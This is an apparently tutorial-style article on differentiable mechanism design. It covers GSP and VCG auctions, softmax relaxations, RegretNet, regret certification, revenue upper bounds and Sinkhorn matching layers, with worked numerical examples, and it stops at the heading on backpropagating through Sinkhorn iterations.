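# Differentiable sorting, matching and optimisation layers in learned auctions and other economic mechanisms

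## Auctions, truthful bidding and why sorting blocks a gradient

An economic mechanism is a rule that uses participants' reports to decide who gets what and, usually, who pays how much. In an auction, the best-known example, bidders report what they would pay, and the rule determines the winners and the prices. For most of the twentieth century, economists derived such rules by hand. Since 2017, a growing number of researchers have instead written them as neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights), and used a computer to tune the weights until the rule earns more revenue or serves the participants better.

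The tuning relies on a gradient, which lists how much the result would change if each weight moved a little. Training repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves the result. But most mechanisms contain a step that picks, ranks or matches, and the output of such a step stays constant over a range of inputs, then jumps. The technical problem is to get a useful gradient through that step without losing the guarantees that make participants willing to report honestly.

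### Mechanisms and honest reports

A mechanism has an allocation rule, which maps everyone's reports to an outcome, and a payment rule, which maps the same reports to a charge for each participant. In the textbook model, a bidder who values what she wins at v and pays p has utility v − p. A bidder who tries to maximise v − p is called a utility maximiser.

A mechanism is truthful if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is individually rational if no truthful participant ends up worse off than by staying out. Regret measures how far a rule falls short of truthfulness. Hold the other bidders' reports fixed, find the misreport that would help bidder i most, and subtract the utility she gets from honesty:

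regret of i = (best utility i could reach with any report) − (utility i gets by reporting truthfully)

Regret is never negative, and a mechanism is truthful exactly when it is zero for every bidder at every combination of values.

The standard truthful mechanism is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. It picks the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each winner the loss her presence causes the others. A bidder's utility then equals the total value to everyone minus an amount she cannot influence, so she does best by reporting honestly, which leads the auctioneer to maximise that total.

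### The generalised second-price auction

Search engines sell advertising space with a different rule, the generalised second-price auction (GSP), which Google introduced in February 2002. GSP auctions brought in over 98 percent of Google's 2005 revenue of $6.14 billion (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006, *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*). GSP's predecessor at the search company Overture made each advertiser pay its own bid. No advertiser wanted to pay more than a cent above its nearest rival, so advertisers fought bidding wars in one-cent steps.

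Their example has three advertisers and two slots. A click is worth $10 to advertiser A, $4 to B and $2 to C. The top slot brings 200 clicks an hour and the second slot 100. GSP assigns the slots in order of bid and charges each winner, per click, the lowest bid that would have kept its slot. If all three bid their true values, A takes the top slot at $4 a click and pays $800 an hour, B takes the second slot at $2 a click and pays $200 an hour, and C gets nothing.

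VCG would place the ads in the same order and charge less. Without A, B would have had 100 more clicks at $4 each, and C would have had the second slot, which is worth $200 to C, so A pays $600. Without B, C would have had the second slot, so B pays $200. For identical bids, GSP payments are never lower than VCG payments.

With these click rates nobody gains by lying, but that changes if the second slot brings 199 clicks instead of 100. Honest bidding still gives A a profit of (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200. If A bids $3, it drops to the second slot, pays C's $2 per click, and makes (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592. A's regret is $392 an hour, so GSP is not truthful for utility maximisers. Under VCG the same lie would reduce A's profit from $1,598 to $1,592.

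Whether this matters in practice depends on what advertisers want. Wilkens, Cavallo and Niazadeh (2017), in *GSP*, argue that advertisers rarely maximise profit. Instead, they buy as much of a target, such as clicks or sales, as they can without exceeding a ceiling on spending per unit. Such a bidder, called a value maximiser, prefers more value as long as the payment stays under her limit, and prefers a lower price only between outcomes of equal value. GSP is truthful for value maximisers, a result that Wilkens and colleagues credit to earlier work by Aggarwal and co-authors.

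The proof uses two properties. A higher bid never gives a bidder a worse slot, and the price is the lowest bid that keeps the slot. Suppose the other bids are fixed at $4 and $2. The top slot then costs A $4 a click and the second $2, whatever A bids. If A bids its true limit, it wins the best slot priced under that limit. A higher bid can only move A to a slot priced above the limit, and a lower bid can only move A to a worse slot. So A, as a value maximiser, bids its limit of $10 and takes the 200 clicks at $4, even when 199 clicks are available at half the price. The argument ignores exact ties, which almost never occur when bids can be any number.

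How closely real advertisers fit this model is an empirical question, but Wilkens and colleagues show that truthful bidding does not require an exact fit. Suppose an advertiser cares about profit but also demands a minimum return γ on spending (γ = 1 means a dollar of profit per dollar spent). It has no reason to misstate the most it will pay if each slot gets at most γ/(1 + γ) times the clicks of the slot above. In the example with 200 and 100 clicks, a required return of 100 percent is enough. With 200 and 199 clicks, the required return would have to be 19,900 percent, which no one demands. The case for GSP is therefore good when slots differ a lot in clicks, but it weakens as they become more alike.

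*Neural Auction* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes two common types of advertiser on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. One caps its bids and the other limits its budget and average cost, and both fit the value-maximiser model. An auction that is truthful for such bidders can still be inefficient. *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) studies automated bidders of this type and measures the ratio of the total value in the worst equilibrium to the best achievable total. This ratio can be as low as 0 for GSP and 1/2 for VCG.

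### Training through the auction

In practice, the auction ranks ads by a score rather than the raw bid. The score is usually the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that a user clicks the ad, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would keep its score above the next one. A neural network can compute the score from the bid and the platform's other data. The auction then turns the scores into slots and prices, and the network is trained to increase the resulting revenue, clicks or sales. Training from the input through to the final result in this way is called "end-to-end". Deep Neural Auction, a second-price auction that Taobao trained through a soft sort, uses this approach.

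Roger Myerson worked out the revenue-maximising auction for a single item in 1981, but according to *Differentiable Economics*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, the case of two items and two bidders still had no analytical solution more than four decades later. In the early 2000s Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed computing mechanisms instead of deriving them, by writing the design problem as a linear programme with one constraint for every possible lie. These programmes grow very fast. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, needed 69 hours to solve one with two bidders, three items and five possible values per item. Their alternative, first posted in June 2017, was RegretNet, a network with softmax output layers that keep allocations feasible. The name "differentiable economics" came out of this work. Curry (2021), in *Advances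 in Deep Learning for Auction Design*, attributes it to David Parkes, one of the co-authors, and traces it to "differentiable programming", Yann LeCun's label for software built from trainable blocks. The term now also covers a neighbouring line of research, which uses gradients to find out how bidders will behave under given rules.

We can add to the example with 200 and 100 clicks a network that has a single weight, w, which multiplies B's bid. The bids stay at $10, $4 and $2, so the scores are 10 for A, 4w for B and 2 for C. Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary auction.

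| Weight w | Top slot, second slot | Total value of clicks per hour | Revenue per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.5 | A, C | $2,200 | 400 + 400w |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | A, B | $2,400 | 800w + 200/w |
| above 2.5 | B, A | $1,800 | 200 + 2,000/w |

Suppose the platform wants to maximise the total value of clicks. Moving w from 1 to 1.01 raises B's score from 4 to 4.04, but the ranking stays A, B, C and the total stays at $2,400, so the slope is zero. It is also zero at 0.3, 2.4 and 7. At 0.5 and 2.5, two scores tie and the total jumps, so it has no slope there. If w starts at 3, where the auction loses $600 of value every hour, a training algorithm that follows the slope will never move it. The same happens in a network with a million weights. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so the zero slope of the ranking makes the gradient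 zero for every weight upstream of it.

Revenue looks easier to train on, since prices depend directly on the scores. At w = 1 its slope is 600, so training raises w. Revenue climbs to almost $2,080 as w nears 2.5, then drops to $1,000 when B overtakes A. The slope just below 2.5 does not reflect this drop. Liu and colleagues point out that a sort produces both sorted values and their positions. The sorted values are piecewise linear and pass on some gradient, while the positions are whole numbers and pass on none.

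Averaging over thousands of auctions smooths the jumps in the objective, but the average of the individual slopes still differs from the slope of the average objective. Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler (2023), in *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets*, illustrate this from the bidder's side with a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. A losing bid has slope zero, because a slightly different bid would still lose. A winning bid has slope −1, because bidding one cent less would have saved one cent.

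Suppose the rival's bid in a first-price auction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A bidder with value v who bids b wins with probability b, so her expected utility is (v − b)b, which has slope v − 2b and is highest at a bid of v/2. Averaging the slopes from individual auctions gives only −b, which pushes the bid down to zero. The average leaves out v − b, the gain from winning auctions she would otherwise have just lost, because that gain comes entirely from the jump in utility when her bid passes the rival's. Networks trained on these sampled slopes do learn to bid zero.

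One can train a network without gradients by perturbing its weights at random, rerunning the auction and keeping the changes that help. This works but is slow. In a small single-item auction, Kohring and colleagues measured about 0.16 seconds per training step for such a method, compared with 0.01 seconds for gradients through a smoothed auction.

### Softmax and temperature

A relaxation is a smooth stand-in for a discrete operation. In *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, a pair of software libraries of relaxations, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026) require a relaxation to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, to have no long flat stretches, and to recover the original operation as its softness shrinks to zero.

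The simplest relaxation replaces "pick the highest score" with softmax. For scores s₁, …, sₙ, option i receives the share

exp(sᵢ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ))

The shares are positive and sum to one, so they can stand for probabilities or for fractions of a divisible good. The number τ is the temperature. With the scores 10, 4 and 2 competing for the top slot, the formula gives:

| τ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average value of a top-slot click | Change in B's share per unit of B's score |
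| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.665 | 0.200 | 0.134 | $7.72 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | $9.58 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | $9.98 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.99999 | 0.000006 | 0.0000001 | $10.00 | 0.00001 |

The hard auction gives A the whole top slot, worth $10 a click. At τ = 5 the slope is usable, but the network trains on an auction that gives a third of that slot to the wrong ads. At τ = 0.5 the auction is almost exact, but the slope is almost zero. Every relaxation has some version of this trade-off, and choosing the temperature is a large part of the practical work.

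Kohring and colleagues applied softmax to the bids in their first-price example and split the price in the same proportions. A losing bidder then receives a small share of the item and pays a small share of the price, so a slightly higher bid gives slightly higher utility, which restores the missing upward gradient. They also prove that an approximate equilibrium of the smoothed auction is an approximate equilibrium of the real one.

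Softmax handles one choice at a time. A page with two slots needs one set of shares per slot, and nothing in the formula stops A from taking most of both.

### Constraints in the architecture and constraints in the loss

A learned mechanism must not sell an item twice, charge bidders more than they bid, or reward them for lying. One way to enforce such a limit is to choose a network whose output satisfies it for any weights. Softmax does this for the rule that the shares of one slot sum to one. Individual rationality is nearly as easy to guarantee if the network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who then pays that fraction of the value she reported for what she won.

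Alternatively, the designer can measure violations during training and subtract a penalty for them. The loss, the number that training drives down, then looks like

loss = −revenue + λ × (total regret)

where λ sets how heavily regret counts. Curry, Fan and colleagues, in *Automated Mechanism Design*, a survey from 2025, give the usual recipe: build in every constraint that the architecture can carry and penalise the rest.

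Truthfulness can be built into the network or encouraged with a penalty. In the one-weight network above, B's score rises with B's bid for any positive w that does not depend on the bid, and each winner pays the lowest bid that keeps its slot. The auction is therefore truthful for value maximisers at w = 1, at w = 3 and at every step of training. For utility maximisers with several items on sale, it is much harder to build in truthfulness without shrinking the set of auctions that the network can represent, so many designers accept a regret penalty.

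How well a penalty works depends on how well the search behind it finds violations. The usual search starts from the honest bid and follows the slope of the bidder's utility towards a better lie. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that this search can stop short of the best lie and so understate the regret. The GSP example with 200 and 199 clicks is an extreme case. A's profit is $1,200 for every bid above $4, so a search that starts at $10 finds no slope to follow and gives a regret of zero, although a bid of $3 would earn A another $392 an hour. Learned networks are smoother than GSP and the error is usually far smaller, but Curry and colleagues note that large violations can be confined to a tiny proportion of bidder types, and that even a small gain from lying may shift bids by much more than that gain once the auction is in use.

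## RegretNet: softmax output layers that keep allocations feasible

RegretNet, the network with which Dütting and colleagues started this line of work, has output layers that guarantee feasible allocations and individual rationality whatever the weights are. A penalty during training discourages auctions in which bidders gain by lying about their values. RegretNet consists of two feed-forward networks that both read every bidder's bid for every item. The allocation network outputs z_ij, the probability that bidder i gets item j, and the payment network sets what each bidder pays.

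Since the outputs are probabilities, the auction is a lottery. This lets RegretNet avoid the zero slope of a hard ranking, because a small change in a score always moves some probability from one bidder to another. After training, the auctioneer draws winners with exactly these probabilities, so there is no hard rule to return to and no temperature to lower. The drawback is that RegretNet's probabilities change gradually where the best auction switches abruptly from "no sale" to "sale".

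### The output layers

The simplest case has additive bidders, who value a set of items at the sum of their values for each item. For each item, the allocation network computes a score for each bidder and one for a dummy bidder, which represents the item going unsold, and applies a softmax to the scores. With scores of 1 and 0 for two bidders and 0 for the dummy, the bidders get the item with probabilities 0.58 and 0.21, and the seller keeps it with probability 0.21. The bidders' probabilities can never add up to more than one, so the seller never promises an item twice.

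The payment network outputs the fraction f_i, between 0 and 1, of the reported value that each bidder pays:

payment of i = f_i × (z_i1 × b_i1 + … + z_im × b_im)

where b_ij is her bid for item j. The bracket is the expected value of her allocation as she reported it, so individual rationality holds on average over the lottery. To protect her in every draw as well, the auctioneer can charge the same fraction of the reported value of whatever she actually wins, which comes to the same payment on average.

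A unit-demand bidder has use for only one item, and her value for a set is her value for the best item in it. Allocations must now obey two rules at once, at most one item per bidder and at most one bidder per item, and a single softmax can enforce only one of them. So the allocation network computes two sets of scores. One softmax runs across the items (plus "no item") for each bidder, the other across the bidders (plus "nobody") for each item, and z_ij is the smaller of the two results. Here is an example with two bidders and two items in which the dummies have probability zero:

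| | Softmax across items | Softmax across bidders | Minimum | Total for the bidder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bidder 1 (item 1, item 2) | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Bidder 2 (item 1, item 2) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.7 |

Item 1 has a total of 1.0 and item 2 a total of 0.6. No total can exceed one, because each entry of the minimum is at most the matching entry of both softmaxes, and those already respect the limits. The auctioneer can carry out the result as a lottery over ordinary assignments:

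- with probability 0.4, bidder 1 gets item 1 and bidder 2 gets item 2;
- with probability 0.2, they get them the other way round;
- with probability 0.3, bidder 1 gets item 1 and bidder 2 gets nothing;
- with probability 0.1, bidder 2 gets item 1 and bidder 1 gets nothing.

The construction can also produce every feasible allocation. Setting both sets of scores to the logarithms of the target probabilities, with the logarithm of the leftover probability as the dummy's score, gives the target allocation. The gradient is easy to compute because the minimum passes it to the smaller of its two inputs. Bidder 1's 0.7 comes from the softmax across bidders, so a training step can raise it only through that softmax's scores.

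The same idea extends to bidders who have a separate value for each bundle of items. The network then uses one softmax per bidder and one per item, and the probability that a bidder gets a bundle is the smallest of the values for that bidder and bundle in her softmax and in the softmax of each item in the bundle. With m items, each bidder has to submit 2^m − 1 bids, so this version suits only a handful of items.

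When RegretNet takes the minimum of the two softmaxes, the totals all equal one only if the softmaxes agree in every entry, which the network does not enforce. Dütting and colleagues call the output doubly stochastic, but their proof establishes only that the totals do not exceed one. This matters when every participant must receive something. *Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions With Differentiable Matching* (Curry, Lyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a publisher whose contracts guarantee each advertiser a fixed number of slots. It replaces the minimum with Sinkhorn matching, an iterative procedure that takes the required totals as an input.

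### Training against the best lie found

Nothing in these layers stops a bidder from gaining by misreporting, so truthfulness depends on training. For each sampled combination of values, the training program searches for every bidder's best lie, starting from some misreport and following the slope of her utility, and counts the gain as her regret. The network's weights then take one step to reduce

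−revenue + Σ λ_i × regret_i + (ρ/2) × (Σ regret_i)²

This is an augmented Lagrangian, a standard way to turn a constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. The program regularly raises each λ_i by ρ times that bidder's remaining regret, so the penalty keeps growing as long as the bidder can gain by lying. With a fixed λ, training would settle where the revenue gained by allowing a little more regret equals the added penalty. The program treats the lie as fixed when it computes the gradient for the weights. This is valid if the lie is the best one, because a small change in the lie around the maximum leaves the bidder's utility unchanged to first order.

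Training takes a lot of computation. Dütting and colleagues trained on 640,000 value combinations in batches of 128 for up to 80 passes, which makes up to 400,000 weight updates, each with 25 steps of the search for misreports. They saved the misreports from one pass as starting points for the next. They also tried picking the best of 100 random misreports instead. This was about four times faster and did as well in small auctions, but it left more regret in large ones, where 100 guesses cover too little of the space. Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* that the starting values of λ and ρ, which the designer has to choose, control how the trained auction trades revenue against regret.

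### Which optimal auctions it recovered

Dütting and colleagues tested RegretNet on five one-bidder, two-item auctions for which economists had already proved the optimum. They measured revenue and average regret on 10,000 new value combinations.

| Bidder's values for the two items | Optimal revenue | RegretNet revenue | Measured regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive, both uniform on [0, 1] | 0.550 | 0.554 | below 0.001 |
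| Additive, uniform on [4, 16] and [4, 7] | 9.781 | 9.734 | below 0.001 |
| Additive, uniform on a triangle | 0.388 | 0.392 | below 0.001 |
| Unit-demand, both uniform on [0, 1] | 0.384 | 0.384 | below 0.001 |
| Unit-demand, both uniform on [2, 3] | 2.137 | 2.137 | below 0.001 |

The learned allocation rules were also close to the proven optimal ones. In the first case, the optimal seller posts a price of 2/3 for either item and about 0.86 for the pair. RegretNet's sale probabilities change at nearly the boundaries these prices imply, although the network had no built-in bundle price.

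RegretNet earns more than the optimum in two rows, which no truthful auction can do. The excess, 0.7 percent in the first row, comes from the small regret that remains. Results from RochetNet, another network in the same paper, support this explanation. RochetNet handles only a single bidder and gives her the best option for her bid from a learned menu of lotteries and prices, so she cannot gain by lying. It matched or fell just short of the optimum in all five cases, with sharper boundaries than RegretNet, and trained in under ten minutes.

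With several bidders, no optimum was known for comparison. For two additive bidders and two items, with all values uniform on [0, 1], RegretNet earned 0.878. The best earlier auctions, found by searching among affine maximisers (a truthful but restricted family), earned 0.862. Dütting and colleagues argued that leftover regret was unlikely to explain a gap of this size. For three items, they compared RegretNet with the linear programme that took 69 hours. RegretNet took about nine hours and earned 1.291, against 1.53 for the programme. But the programme had rounded the values to five levels, and on unrounded values its auction had an average regret of 0.019 and overcharged some honest bidders. The largest RegretNet auction had five bidders and ten items and trained in under 13 hours.

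### Why measured regret is a lower bound

The search for a bidder's most profitable lie can miss it, so the measured regret can be too low but never too high. To reduce this error, Dütting and colleagues ran 2,000 gradient ascent steps from each of 1,000 random starting points for every bidder and test case, and kept the largest gain. They also proved that regret on a large enough training sample carries over to fresh samples, but the proof assumes the exact maximum is found, so it does not cover errors in the search.

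Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, replaced the search with a solver that finds the exact maximum. This works because many networks are piecewise linear. A ReLU unit, the most common building block, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and one yes-or-no variable can record which case applies. A whole network then becomes a set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, and an integer-programming solver can find the bid that gives a bidder the highest utility and prove that no other bid is better.

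RegretNet's output layers do not fit this format, so Curry and colleagues changed them. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, which returns the valid set of shares closest to the scores. For the scores 2, 0.5 and 0, softmax gives 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, while sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, but it brings back some of the flat stretches that softmax avoids. The payment is harder to fit because it multiplies the learned fraction by the allocation and the bid. They tried a slower solver that accepts such products, and a network that outputs payments directly and learns individual rationality through another penalty. This network charged an honest bidder more than her allocation was worth in about 5 percent of cases, usually by a tiny amount.

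The first two rows below use built-in individual rationality, and the others use the penalty. All values are drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and the regrets are averages.

| Bidders × items | Solving time per certificate | Regret found by search | Certified regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 2 | 7 seconds | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 2 × 2 (first bidder) | 6 seconds | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| 3 × 2 | 5 seconds | not given | 0.021 |
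| 3 × 3 | 72 seconds | not given | 0.024 |
| 2 × 3 | 161 seconds | not given | 0.034 |

In the small auctions that Curry and colleagues tested, the search typically found only 60 to 80 percent of the true regret. Their search was weaker than that of Dütting and colleagues because it took 1,000 steps from the honest bid, so the shortfall in the original RegretNet results may be smaller. The certified regrets are still far above the 0.001 reported for RegretNet. Curry and colleagues say that their networks perform worse and that they do not know whether the changed layers or the tuning caused this. A few value combinations had a regret of about 0.1, which the averages hide.

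Each certificate covers one bidder at one combination of values. The checks covered 1,000 combinations in the small auctions and 250 in the larger ones, leaving the rest of the value space unchecked. The problem gets harder with more items because the solver has to search bids with more dimensions, but extra bidders add little difficulty because only one lies at a time. The method was still slow six years later. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) applies integer-programming checks to single-item auctions, and these took 21 to 100 minutes for its ten test auctions.

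### Upper bounds on what a truthful auction can earn

Another way to test a learned auction, without searching for profitable misreports, is to compare its revenue with the most that any truthful auction could earn. A network that earns more than this limit must be exploitable, whatever its measured regret. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) compute such limits for auctions with several bidders and items in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*.

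Their method attaches a non-negative weight to every truthfulness constraint, that is, to every pair of a true value and a false report. The weights behave like a flow. Each possible value starts with its own probability and sends everything it holds either to other values, which stand for the lies it might tell, or to an exit, which stands for staying out of the auction. If the flow balances at every value, payments drop out of the calculation, and only an adjusted or "virtual" value remains:

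virtual value of v = v − (1 / probability of v) × Σ (flow from v′ to v) × (v′ − v)

No truthful auction can earn more than the average of the highest virtual value for each item, with negative values counted as zero.

Suppose one bidder values a single item at $1 or $2 with equal probability. If the flow of 0.5 from the $2 value goes straight to the exit, the virtual values are $1 and $2, and the revenue bound is $1.50, which is valid but loose. If the flow goes to the $1 value instead, the virtual value of $1 falls to 1 − (0.5/0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0, and the bound is half of $2, or $1. A fixed price of $1 earns exactly $1, so this bound is tight.

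Jiang and colleagues use a neural network to choose the flow. For each value, a softmax sets the share that goes to each destination, and solving a system of linear equations turns these shares into a balanced flow. The architecture again enforces the constraint, so a badly trained network may give a loose bound but still gives a valid one. The calculation uses a grid of values, and a further theorem extends the result to uniformly distributed continuous values. For the first auction in the table of known optima, the method gives a bound of 0.552, compared with the exact optimum of 0.549 (which Dütting and colleagues round to 0.550).

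For two bidders and two items, no truthful auction can earn more than 0.892. GemNet, a later network whose auctions are exactly truthful, earns 0.876, within 1.8 percent of the optimum. This also supports what Dütting and colleagues argued about their gain over affine maximisers, since a truthful auction can earn almost all of their 0.878. But the RegretNet auction in Jiang and colleagues' comparison earned 0.908 with a measured regret of only 0.001. That is at least 0.016 more than any truthful auction can earn, and this excess is many times the regret. A tiny measured regret therefore does not mean that the revenue is close to what a truthful auction could earn.

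The evidence is less clear for three bidders and two items, where the bound is 1.120, RegretNet earned 1.111 and GemNet earned 1.079. This bound does not show that RegretNet's revenue is unattainable. The grid is the main obstacle to larger cases, because the number of value combinations grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. For non-uniform values, Jiang and colleagues report bounds only for the gridded auction, because the correction needed for continuous values is too large on a coarse grid.

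### Looking inside a trained auction

Neither method explains why a particular network lets bidders gain by lying. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this question in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* with a sparse autoencoder, a tool from language model research. This second network learns to represent the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few features. They applied it to CITransNet, a successor of RegretNet that also takes in information about the bidders and items, in an auction with two bidders and five items. The autoencoder represented each internal state of 64 numbers using at most 32 out of 512 features. When they fed the reconstructed states back into the network, the allocations and payments hardly changed.

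They then turned each feature off, halved it and doubled it, and recorded the effect on outcomes such as revenue or the share of a bidder's value that she pays. For 165 of the 512 features, the chosen outcome moved steadily in the predicted direction. They also repeated the search for lies after each change, and found that strengthening a feature significantly raised regret for 26 of the 165 and lowered it for 17. The largest effects on regret came from features that govern how much of the value bidders keep, and doubling the worst of these added 0.033 to the average regret.

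In a separate single-item network, one feature was almost inactive whenever Myerson's optimal auction would leave the item unsold, though the network had never been given that rule. Doubling this feature moved the auction slightly closer to Myerson's. Kong and colleagues suggest that designers could adjust such features to reduce regret without retraining, but they have not yet built an auction this way. Their regret figures are also lower bounds, because they come from a numerical search.

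## Sinkhorn matching: auctions in which every bidder gets a set number of items

Sinkhorn matching lets a seller guarantee every bidder a set number of items, which RegretNet's output layer cannot do. *Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions With Differentiable Matching*, by Curry and colleagues, keeps RegretNet's payment network and regret penalty but replaces its output layer with a small optimisation problem. The allocation network outputs a cost for each pair of bidder and item instead of a probability. The layer then finds a low-cost matching that gives each bidder the required number of items.

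### The matching programme

With n bidders and m items, let P_ij be the probability that bidder i gets item j, and C_ij the cost that the network has put on that pair. As in RegretNet, there is also a dummy bidder (an extra row) and a dummy item (an extra column). The problem is to

minimise Σ P_ij × C_ij, where P_ij ≥ 0, row i adds up to a_i and column j adds up to b_j

This is a linear programme, because the cost and the constraints are all linear in P. The row and column totals determine the kind of auction:

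| | Total for each bidder | Total for the dummy bidder | Total for each item | Total for the dummy item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most k items per bidder | k | m | 1 | kn |
| Exactly k items per bidder | k | m − kn | 1 | 0 |

In an "at most k" auction, a bidder who wins fewer than k items fills the rest of her row with the dummy item. An "exactly k" auction has no dummy item, so each bidder's row must sum to k over the real items alone. The dummy bidder takes the m − kn items left over, so there must be at least kn items. k can also differ between bidders. The network stays the same in all these cases, whereas RegretNet needs a new output layer for each type of demand.

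### From probabilities to an actual allocation

Suppose that two bidders must get exactly one of three items each, and that the layer returns these probabilities:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bidder 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Bidder 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unsold | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Every row and column sums to one, so the matrix is doubly stochastic. The seller cannot draw each item's winner separately, because bidder 1 would then get nothing 28 percent of the time and sometimes win two items.

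Birkhoff's theorem, also known as the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, solves this problem. Every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of matchings, so the seller can draw a whole matching at random and still give each bidder every item with the stated probability. To find the lottery, pick a matching that uses only positive entries, give it the smallest of those entries as its probability, subtract, and repeat. Here the procedure gives:

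- with probability 0.5, bidder 1 gets item 1 and bidder 2 gets item 3;
- with probability 0.3, bidder 1 gets item 2 and bidder 2 gets item 1;
- with probability 0.1, bidder 1 gets item 3 and bidder 2 gets item 1;
- with probability 0.1, bidder 1 gets item 3 and bidder 2 gets item 2.

Budish, Che and colleagues (2013), in *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, extended the theorem to participants who receive several items and to many other constraints, such as quotas for groups of students. They also point out that one matrix can correspond to very different lotteries. If two people share four items and each has a one-half chance of getting each item, one lottery may give the two best items to the same person, while another always gives each person one of them. A bidder with additive values has the same expected utility either way, so the seller can choose the more even lottery without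 affecting truthfulness.

Birkhoff's theorem also explains why the linear programme is hard to train through. The cost of a lottery is the average cost of its matchings, so no lottery has a lower cost than its lowest-cost matching, and the programme always has an ordinary matching among its solutions. Geometrically, the matchings are the corners of the set of permitted matrices, and the solution stays at one corner until a change in the costs gives another corner a lower cost.

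### Smoothing the jump

The smallest case is two bidders and two items, with exactly one item each. Either bidder 1 gets item 1 and bidder 2 gets item 2 (the diagonal matching), or they get them the other way round. If the diagonal matching has probability p, the total cost is a constant plus pΔ, where

Δ = C₁₁ + C₂₂ − C₁₂ − C₂₁

The optimal choice is p = 1 when Δ is negative and p = 0 when Δ is positive. The solution jumps at Δ = 0 and has slope zero everywhere else, as a hard ranking does.

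Curry and colleagues smooth the programme by adding an entropy term, ε Σ P_ij log P_ij, to the cost. The quantity P log P is zero when P is 0 or 1 and negative in between, so the term favours spreading the probability out, and ε sets how strongly. In the two-by-two case, p and 1 − p each appear twice in the matrix, so the problem becomes to minimise

pΔ + 2ε [p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

The slope of this expression is Δ + 2ε log(p/(1 − p)). Setting it to zero gives

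p = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/2ε)), with slope dp/dΔ = −p(1 − p)/(2ε)

For Δ = −0.2, where the diagonal matching is the cheaper one, the formulas give:

| ε | Probability p of the cheaper matching | Size of the slope dp/dΔ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 0.005 | almost exactly 1 | 0.0000002 |

With ε = 0.5, the layer chooses the worse matching 45 percent of the time. With ε = 0.005, it nearly always chooses correctly, but the gradient is too small to train on. At an exact tie, however, the size of the gradient is 1/(8ε), which is 25 for ε = 0.005. A small ε concentrates the gradient in a narrow band around ties, so value combinations outside that band contribute almost nothing to training.

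### The Sinkhorn algorithm

Larger problems have no such formula. Marco Cuturi observed in 2013 that a simple old procedure, the Sinkhorn algorithm, solves the smoothed programme quickly on graphics processors. It starts from the matrix with entries exp(−C_ij/ε), multiplies each row by whatever number gives it the right total, then does the same for each column, and repeats. Correcting the columns disturbs the rows, but by less each time. To avoid extremely large and small numbers, Curry and colleagues keep the logarithms of these multipliers instead:

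f_i = ε log a_i − ε log Σ_j exp((g_j − C_ij)/ε)

g_j = ε log b_j − ε log Σ_i exp((f_i − C_ij)/ε)

P_ij = exp((f_i + g_j − C_ij)/ε)

For example, suppose ε = 0.05. Bidder 1's costs are 0 for item 1 and 0.2 for item 2, and bidder 2's are 0.1 for both, so Δ is again −0.2.

| Step | Bidder 1 (item 1, item 2) | Bidder 2 (item 1, item 2) | Totals that are still wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescale rows | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.50 | items: 1.48 and 0.52 |
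| Rescale columns | 0.66, 0.03 | 0.34, 0.97 | bidders: 0.70 and 1.30 |
| Rescale rows | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.26, 0.74 | items: 1.21 and 0.79 |
| Rescale columns | 0.79, 0.06 | 0.21, 0.94 | bidders: 0.85 and 1.15 |
| Limit | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.88 | none |

The first row of the table applies an ordinary softmax to each bidder, which allocates almost 1.5 units of item 1 when only one is available. Further rescaling shifts bidder 2 towards item 2, although she is indifferent between the items, because bidder 1 has a stronger preference for item 1.

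In this example, getting all totals within 1 percent takes seven cycles of rows and columns, compared with one cycle at ε = 0.5 and 50 at ε = 0.005. Peyré and Cuturi (2018) describe the same slowdown as ε approaches zero in *Computational Optimal Transport*. *SOTAlign* (2026), which uses the algorithm to align image and language models, states that the number of iterations grows as 1/ε². A single set of row and column totals cannot express every constraint, so *LinSATNet* (2024) extends the algorithm to several sets at once.

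### Backpropagating through the iterations

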